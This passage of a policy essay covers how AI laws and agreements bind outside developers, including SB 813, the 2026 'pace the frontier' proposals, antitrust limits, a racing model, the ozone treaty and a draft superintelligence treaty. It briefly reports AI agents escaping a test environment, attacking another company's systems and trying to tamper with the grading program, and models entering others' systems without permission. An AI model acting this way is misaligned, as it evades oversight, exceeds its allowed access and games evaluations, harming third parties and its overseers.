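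### When a withheld benefit becomes a penalty

SB 813 originally offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which certification by an approved private body would have defeated a claim for injury or property damage, unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. The committee's staff objected that immunity reduces the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses that others caused. They also noted that the certifying bodies would have audited their own independence, and that the organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become one.

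According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May 2025 the bill gave certified developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have tried to rebut that presumption. The final law drops it, and the jury weighs an audit with the rest of the evidence.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom but writing for himself, proposed a reward between these extremes. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable if a model escaped during testing and defrauded strangers. Several private bodies would compete to certify developers. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection, which gives careful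 companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity networks, whose owners aren't liable for crimes that customers commit using them. He imagines a world where people have the minds of apes, and someone discovers a spring whose water makes them intelligent and starts selling the water. He thinks it would be absurd to hold the seller responsible for everything people then did with their intelligence.

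If Ball's argument is right, Alder should not have to pay for its customers' crimes either, because its model is as much a general tool as a certified company's. His proposal to withhold the protection until Alder accepts certification would then leave Alder worse off than it is entitled to be, which makes the offer look like a threat. If Ball is wrong, and developers should pay when careless safeguards let criminals in, Alder loses nothing it was owed. But the protection would then come at the expense of the hospital, which never joined the scheme and would lose a good claim because the company that harmed it had a certificate.

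Ball could reply that certified companies will usually have taken enough care to win such suits anyway, so the protection mainly saves everybody the cost of litigation. That cost is high, since by the estimates he cites, only about half of the money paid out in American tort cases reaches the victims. But this reply depends on certifiers doing their job well, which nobody can know in advance. SB 813 deals with this more fairly, because a careful company gets some credit for its audit and a hospital with strong evidence can still win. However, that credit may be too small to persuade many companies to be audited.

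Smaller European fines for signatories raise the same question. Suppose the Commission would fine a signatory €7 million for a security failure and Meta €10 million for an identical one. If the failure deserves a €10 million fine, the signatory has received a discount for its promise to cooperate, much as a defendant may get a shorter sentence for pleading guilty. If the Commission would have fined everyone €7 million without the Code, Meta is paying an extra €3 million for refusing to sign. Meta could not easily find out which was true, so the Commission should explain how it calculated the undiscounted fine.

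### Companies that the laws leave out

Some American laws require safety measures only from large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Companies that pass the compute threshold but earn less have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

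In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. It adds a yearly independent audit, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Because the bill would bind both companies and exempt their small competitors, it seems unlikely to be an attempt to shut those competitors out. A draft federal bill would go further by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

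None of these laws covers Alder. Its revenue of $12 million is about a fortieth of the revenue threshold, and its training run was 3 per cent of the size threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should pay less attention to the size of a training run and more to the company. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models like it do better with more computing time for each question, which a training threshold does not count. Regulators would also find it hard to decide whether the training total should include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

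Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. They expect this threshold to cover the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The rules could then address risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems or a leak of secret research methods. They see the main purpose of early regulation as finding out how dangerous frontier systems are, and the largest developers are most likely to encounter new dangers first.

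A spending test also seems better than a revenue test. A company could spend billions of investors' money on a powerful model before selling anything, and a revenue test would exempt it from the main duties.

Exempting small companies makes sense when the concern is competitive pressure, because a company years behind exerts hardly any. It also makes sense for expensive audits. An audit costing $1 million a year would take at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue, but more than 8 per cent of Alder's.

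The case for exempting small companies is much weaker when the worry is theft, because thieves care about what a model can do and how well its owner guards it. On the figures used earlier, exempting 300 companies like Alder would leave about a one-in-four chance of at least one theft a year. A better rule would require basic security from anyone who holds a model with dangerous abilities, and require yearly audits and long safety plans only from the biggest companies. Where basic security would take a far larger share of a small company's revenue than of other companies' revenue, public funds could cover part of the cost.

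Conduct that nobody can check is an intermediate case. Ball estimates that an ability that is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so, so a company like Alder may soon be able to build what only the largest companies can build now. By then regulators should know more about which tests matter, and running a short list of them might cost Alder very little. This supports exempting small companies until cheap tests exist, but not for as long as they stay small.

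### Laws made without the outsider's vote

A legislature may bind companies that never agreed to its rules, and Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) offers a reason that doesn't depend on consent. People who live together need common rules but disagree about what they should be, and a democratic vote treats their judgments as equal. Someone who ignores the result because she prefers her own rule puts her judgment above everyone else's. A parliament therefore has a standing to set Alder's testing period that ten companies lack.

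Simmons would doubt that an equal vote is enough. If your neighbours invite you to vote on the colour of your house, and you lose, you don't have to repaint it. The democrat can answer that the colour of your house is mostly your own business, whereas badly guarded weights endanger people who have no control over them. That answer works for a security rule but not for a rule that would make Alder pay dues to a trade association, even if a majority voted for it.

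People who live outside the legislature's territory can also object that they did not elect it. Meta's American managers and employees generally have no vote in European elections. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state owes democratic justification to everyone it coerces, including foreigners. On that principle, Americans who face European fines could ask for a say in the rules.

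Meta declined to sign the Code and went on doing business in Europe, which is some evidence that the Code was not forced on companies. The Act is compulsory, but only for companies that choose to put models on the European market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the pork sold there came from farms in other states. Those farmers had no vote in California, but they could still sell the same pork elsewhere. AI companies can sometimes keep a product out of a regulated market too. In 2024 Meta decided against an EU release of some models that handled both images and text, and blamed the uncertainty of European regulation.

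Leaving the European market is harder for a company that earns much of its income there. If Alder left, it would escape the European rules, but a thief could still copy its weights from an American server and use them against a hospital in Lisbon. Europeans would then have no power to regulate the source of the risk. So although a foreign company can complain that it did not vote for the law, the people its carelessness endangers can likewise complain that they have no say over the company.

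A foreign developer should at least be able to comment on a proposed rule, read the reasons for it and appeal to a court. SB 813 requires the agency to consult start-ups as appropriate and to include engineers from competing companies in its working groups, but the agency sets the final criteria. An earlier draft would have given companies of Alder's size a larger role by reserving one of seven seats on a new state commission for a business with fewer than 100 workers. The final law creates no commission.

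### American limits on licensing

A legislature that has the right to regulate AI may still choose unlawful means. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider an American system in which developers would need government approval before training or releasing certain models. They think courts would probably uphold it if Congress passed a new law to create it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on a matter of great economic or political importance, so officials could not simply read a power to license AI models into an old statute. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

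Alder might argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its model. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A district court agreed with him that his program was speech, but the case set no binding precedent.

Even if a model counts as speech, a licensing system can be lawful when it has procedural safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court set out these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and make sure that a court could rule promptly. Deadlines matter a great deal to a small company like Alder, which would spend about $5 million on idle staff while it waited a year for an answer. A slow regulator could put it out of business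 without refusing it a licence.

A law that made AI research secret would have to meet a stricter legal standard. Mark and Scher compare it to the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research, and conclude that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect fewer problems with the constitutional guarantee of due process, but advise lawmakers to make clear when a developer becomes entitled to approval. Alder can demand a licence if the law requires the regulator to license any model that passes a test, but has a much weaker claim if the law only allows the regulator to do so.

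These limits apply to governments, so a cloud company can drop Alder because it dislikes what Alder publishes, and Alder would have no First Amendment claim against it. An official might therefore try to get around the limits by asking suppliers to act instead. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator had violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she pressed insurers to stop dealing with a gun-rights group because of its views. So if an official objected to Alder's publications and threatened to investigate a cloud company unless it dropped Alder, Alder could sue the official.

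## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the firms that have not joined

So far, competitive pressure has been the weakest reason for binding an outsider, because a rival that responds by cutting its own testing makes that bad decision itself. In 2026 it became the main reason leading AI developers gave for wanting a common limit on how fast they develop AI. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so the limit would have to cover every company near the frontier, including any that never agreed to it.

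### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the statement had more than 1,300 signatories and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

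Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it too, and on 12 September he published a plan of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company's computers. He proposed three steps:

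1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.

2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.

3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

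*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival laboratories responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. These replies committed the three men to rather little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

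On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls and an independent board committee, and to use an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

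Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the accord's ceremony without signing. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but its signatories will meet regularly to write standards that Congress may later turn into law. Those standards would then bind companies that had no part in the meetings. Cities similarly adopted an electrical code that the steel producers had helped to shape.

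### What Amodei wants for companies that refuse

In a passage of the essay quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei writes that the most effective method is to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He also calls on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Since laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

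Under this plan, a government would compel companies to comply, which avoids the objection that ten companies have no right to command an eleventh. The plan covers only frontier companies, so it would leave out a firm as small as Alder.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them as compulsory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block an unsafe model, embedded evaluators, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. Amodei still rejects a full pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than he does, proposing a bill to outlaw superintelligent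 AI permanently.

Anthropic also announced two measures of its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this absurdly little. He assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

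A binding AI law is possible but not imminent. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

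### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition might make AI developers less careful. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

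The model also includes the number of teams, n, and the highest capability a team can have, μ. Every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely. The last quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

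Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, every team sets s to μ ÷ (n × e), capped at 1.

If μ = 0.9 and e = 0.6, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.011. Winning is worth 0.45 more to it than losing, so it would gain about 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would be 0.01 less likely to be safe, so it would also lose about 0.005, leaving it no better off.

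Suppose a third team enters. Each team now wins only a third of the time, so the expected loss from cutting safety by 0.01 drops to about 0.003, while the gain is still 0.005. Every team therefore cuts safety until s falls to 0.5. This doubles the chance of disaster, although the newcomer is no more reckless than the others.

| Number of teams | Safety if enmity is 0.6 | Safety if enmity is 0.3 |
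|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Adding a team makes every team less careful whenever μ is less than e times the new number of teams. In the right-hand column, where enmity (e) is lower, adding a third team makes no difference, but adding a fourth makes every team less careful.

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Each team then sets its level of care, s, at c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e), where c is its capability, n is the number of teams and e is enmity. A team of any given capability still takes less care when it has more rivals. However, the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and more capable teams take more care. When enmity is below one-seventh, this second effect is larger, so a third team makes the winner slightly safer on average.

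If all teams know each other's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, because any more care would tempt the second team to overtake it by taking less. With enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.45, the leader's safety level is 0.75. A newcomer only 0.15 behind the leader would lower it to 0.25, but a newcomer behind the second team would not change it.

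Alder is in the same position as that last newcomer. Everyone can see that it is far behind, so it gives the leaders no reason to cut their testing. The result would be different for Birch, a hypothetical large developer that has also refused to join but is only a few months behind the leader.

These results come from a model with invented figures, and nobody has estimated μ or e for actual AI companies. The teams in the model run one race for one prize, whereas real companies compete over many products for years. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test of an unreleased system.

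The model also gives no reason to single out the newcomer, because the remaining two teams' care would return to 0.75 whichever of the three dropped out. So if the model justifies anything, it justifies a limit on all the teams, and the leaders can't use it to support a rule that binds only late arrivals.

### Outsiders who follow and leaders who break in

The outsiders that worry people most may be developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. How much this adds to risk depends partly on how far these models trail the best ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to eight months.

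Both estimates predate the rapid progress that alarmed Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in his November essay that US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Amodei is a competitor with an interest in the answer, and his figure measures a country's lag rather than that of open-weight models specifically. But all three estimates imply that within about a year, outsiders can offer roughly what the leaders can do today. If a leading model can help a criminal attack a power grid, defenders have that long to strengthen the grid before anyone can get a similar model without safeguards.

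The leaders have some control over this timetable, because a dangerous ability usually appears in their models first. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that laboratories outside the United States make much of their progress by building on what American companies release, but admits that this is a guess and proposes measuring it. If it is right, the leaders could slow their followers by releasing less, even without any power over them.

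The serious incidents of 2026 involved models from large AI developers. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, according to a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and some tried to interfere with the program that was grading the test. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident during testing.

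These were direct risks, since they did not involve a stolen model or misuse by a customer. All three companies signed the accord, but the victim, Hugging Face, did not.

That doesn't prove that small companies are safer. They run fewer agents on less capable models, and fewer laws require them to report what goes wrong, so an accident at a company like Alder might never become public. Still, the leading companies can hardly claim that the danger lies mainly outside their group, and an honest agreement among them would have to start with their own test environments.

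### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as unlawful in itself, like the joint refusal alleged in the gas heater case. Holland & Knight warns that a pact to limit training compute or the use of AI in AI research could count as a restriction of output. If a court decided that the pact was only that, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful.

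In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected safety, though it didn't deny that cheap work can be dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held the boycott illegal without weighing its effects. The Court was more flexible in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). It weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams cooperate, but it still struck the limit down. AI developers would find it hard to use this exception for activities that require cooperation, because each can build a model without the others' agreement.

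A company can still lawfully admit evaluators or delay its own model if it decides to do so independently. Companies can also do safety research together, and an American statute on joint research partially protects such ventures. Holland & Knight distinguishes a promise to slow down collectively, which is legally risky, from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But the second promise doesn't relieve competitive pressure, and relieving that pressure is the reason for wanting an agreement.

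Amodei therefore mentions, in a footnote, government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. The Defense Production Act provides some precedent. It lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did in 2020 for companies supplying medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

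*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". That suspicion would be easier to answer if the exemption covered only named safety measures, banned any discussion of prices or customers, and expired after a year or two unless the government renewed it. The talks should also be on the record, so that companies that did not take part could learn what competitors had said about them.

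A waiver would permit members to restrain themselves but would give them no authority over Birch. An agreement among them not to sell chips to Birch would be a boycott, which the waiver should expressly forbid. A statute can bind Birch without these difficulties, because a company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law also allows the leading companies to ask for a statute jointly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, that competitors may lobby together even for a law that hurts their rivals.

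### Whether the rules protect the companies that ask for them

Critics worry about that freedom to lobby. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everybody else. The article draws on the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor when the shops were shut. According to the article, the moral advocate and the one who profits are the same person in this case.

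The American Conservative makes a similar charge and adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Investors in start-ups also have a stake. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warns that without start-ups, large, wealthy companies would control the market.

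The usual reply is that the proposed duties fall on the largest companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, describes one such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed body to assess their safety continuously. Alder's revenue is about a four-hundredth of the revenue threshold. The article's concern is instead a shortage of assessors. If only three firms qualify as assessors and an appointment takes nine months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits. The bill's sponsors seem to have foreseen this, since the bill would require a federal watchdog to study the market for assessors every year.

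*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted shelter from competition and liability would probably have asked for both protections. Amodei also called the six-week delay "very substantial", and if Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it would give up half its lead. That partly answers Sacks's challenge. However, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the plan would ruin the company.

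Exempting small companies answers only part of the objection, because a common speed limit would also keep companies near the front from overtaking the leader. Suppose Birch is 90 days behind Anthropic, and neither may start work on its next model until 90 days after finishing the last one. (The real proposal is milder, since it only stops the new model from helping with that work.) Birch stays 90 days behind for as long as the rule lasts. If only Anthropic waited, Birch would catch up after one model. In his first essay, Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

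There is still a safety reason to bind Birch. In the version of the racing model where everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. A rule that let Birch catch up would therefore make the race more dangerous just when both companies were most capable. This argument has merit, but a company that wanted to keep its lead would make it too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to giving such power to the head of the company Karpf thinks is winning.

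Mixed motives don't make a rule unjust. If evaluators prevent a repeat of what happened in July, they are worth having even if Anthropic profits. But the motives are a reason not to let the leading companies set the details that determine which companies bear the burden, such as the length of the wait, the spending threshold and the list of approved evaluators.

### What an agreement could ask of a firm that did not write it

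It can ask Birch to prove what it says about its own models. An embedded evaluator would answer the complaint that nobody can check Birch's conduct, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a company like Birch may pose a direct risk without knowing it. But Birch should not have to open more of its work than the members do. Mowshowitz reports that the leading laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Birch has trade secrets too, and more reason to worry about them if the evaluator's next client is a rival. It would help to bar the evaluator from working for a competitor for, say, a year afterward.

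Alder needs lighter oversight. It trains one modest model a year, and two permanent evaluators at $300,000 each would cost it 5 per cent of its revenue. A short inspection before release, together with the basic security rule, would address most fair complaints. Alder could also be required to report serious incidents, which would cost it almost nothing if none occurred.

Waiting is a much heavier demand, and the best reason to require it is what the outsider's own systems might do. If Birch uses a new model to design the next one before anyone understands the first, it risks losing control of the result, however its rivals react. A legislature could require a wait for the same reason that it requires tests of a new aircraft. The rule would apply only to companies whose models reached a stated level of capability, so it would not cover Alder, whose models come nowhere near the frontier.

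If the only reason to restrict Birch is that it makes its rivals nervous, the case is weaker but not hopeless. No company in a race can relieve the pressure alone, and Birch is under the same pressure as the rest. A public authority could fairly impose one limit on all of them, provided that Birch could argue against it beforehand and that the limit expired unless the legislature renewed it. The authority could also require the members to share what they learned about safety during the wait, since Birch would have been held back too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal for a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, under which companies might have to spend all their compute on running existing models. Such a rule would at least leave leading companies little room to write themselves an exception.

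It would be unfair to ask Birch to wait while the members carried on, because the duty of fair play, as Hart and Rawls described it, is owed to people who have restrained themselves. By December 2026 there was little common restraint. Anthropic had announced a delay and a 14-day rule, and OpenAI had paused some of its training after the July incident. Google had signed the accord, and its laboratory's co-founder had praised Amodei's essay, but according to Freedom Bunker it released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Releasing models quickly is different from training them quickly, and the accord forbade neither. But most of the signatories had not begun to slow down, so a company that stayed outside that autumn could not have been free-riding on their restraint.

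## Treaties and the states outside them: ozone and superintelligence

A legislature can bind Birch without its agreement, but no legislature has that power over states. Amodei's third step, an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments, would have to be a treaty or something like one, and any government could decline to sign. Simmons's consent requirement is controversial when he applies it to persons, but a similar requirement for states is settled law. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, a state outside the treaty takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts that duty in writing.

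A treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty once nearly all states follow it as law, though a state that has objected from the start is usually exempt. The United Nations Security Council can also give binding orders to every UN member, because each accepted that power when it joined. In 2004 the Council required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

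Most treaties rely on a simpler method, withholding. Their members may choose whom they trade with, so a state outside a treaty can have no duty under it and still be unable to buy what it needs. The best-known success of withholding is in protecting the ozone layer.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals that were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect at the start of 1989. Rich members promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments replaced this target with an almost complete ban from 1996.

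Article 4 restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them as well. In 1993 members also stopped importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics, and decided that this was impractical.

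An outsider could object that it was entitled to this trade. Countries in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had promised to treat one another's goods alike, so the ban might leave an outsider that belonged to that agreement worse off than it was entitled to be. That would make the ban coercive in the sense used here. But the agreement allowed measures to protect human life and health if they did not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. A ban on trade with a country that used no more CFCs than the ozone treaty's members did would have been hard to defend under this exception.

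The treaty avoided the problem with an exemption that let members keep trading with a non-member if their annual meeting found that the country complied fully with the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. Members therefore demanded certain conduct, which a country could in principle adopt without joining. Alder would like its safety body to make the same offer.

The exemption had strict terms. The outsider also had to comply with Article 4 by refusing to trade in CFCs with other outsiders, so it had to help enforce a treaty it had not signed. The members decided whether it qualified, at a meeting where it had no vote. A poor country also did better by joining. Members that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years, but outsiders using the exemption had to follow the timetable for rich countries.

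Joining also brought money to poorer countries. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer members the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. Seven poorer countries and seven richer ones share control of the fund's executive committee. The fund compensated countries that had done little to cause the problem, roughly in line with Nozick's principle of compensation.

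### Why so few countries stayed out

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains the treaty's success through its trade ban, which changed what each country wanted to do depending on how many others had already joined.

Suppose a country does $1 million of trade a year in refrigerators and coolants with each of 100 others, and meeting the treaty's limits would cost it $20 million a year. The treaty bans trade in these goods between members and non-members. When 30 of the 100 have joined, staying out is worth $70 million a year and joining is worth $10 million, after subtracting the cost of meeting the limits. When 90 have joined, staying out is worth $10 million and joining is worth $70 million. The two choices are equal at 60 members. Below that number, countries have a reason to leave, and above it, they have a reason to join.

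The ozone layer does not enter this calculation, because the country gets nearly the same protection whether or not it joins. That would normally make free-riding tempting. Barrett thinks the treaty got past the tipping point partly because it could not take effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant no country had to cut itself off from most of its customers in the hope that others would follow.

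A threat to stop trading often fails because carrying it out hurts the country that made it. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat to ban trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they kept buying from non-members, CFC factories would move to those countries and undo the members' cuts.

The treaty had about 30 parties when it took effect. Timor-Leste became the 196th in September 2009, at which point every UN member state belonged. It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved, since the fund was paying poorer countries to join and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market in the same years. But members rarely had to carry out the threat, as one would expect if it worked.

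### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains the full text of a possible treaty. Superintelligence here means AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and describes its numbers as guesses.

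| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

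Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, according to the paper's calculations. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and somebody with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

Members would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one. Members could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Better methods let developers do more with less computing power, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and allows interviews with researchers to check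 that they have stopped.

The treaty would last indefinitely. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after removing or permanently disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

### What the draft provides for countries that do not sign

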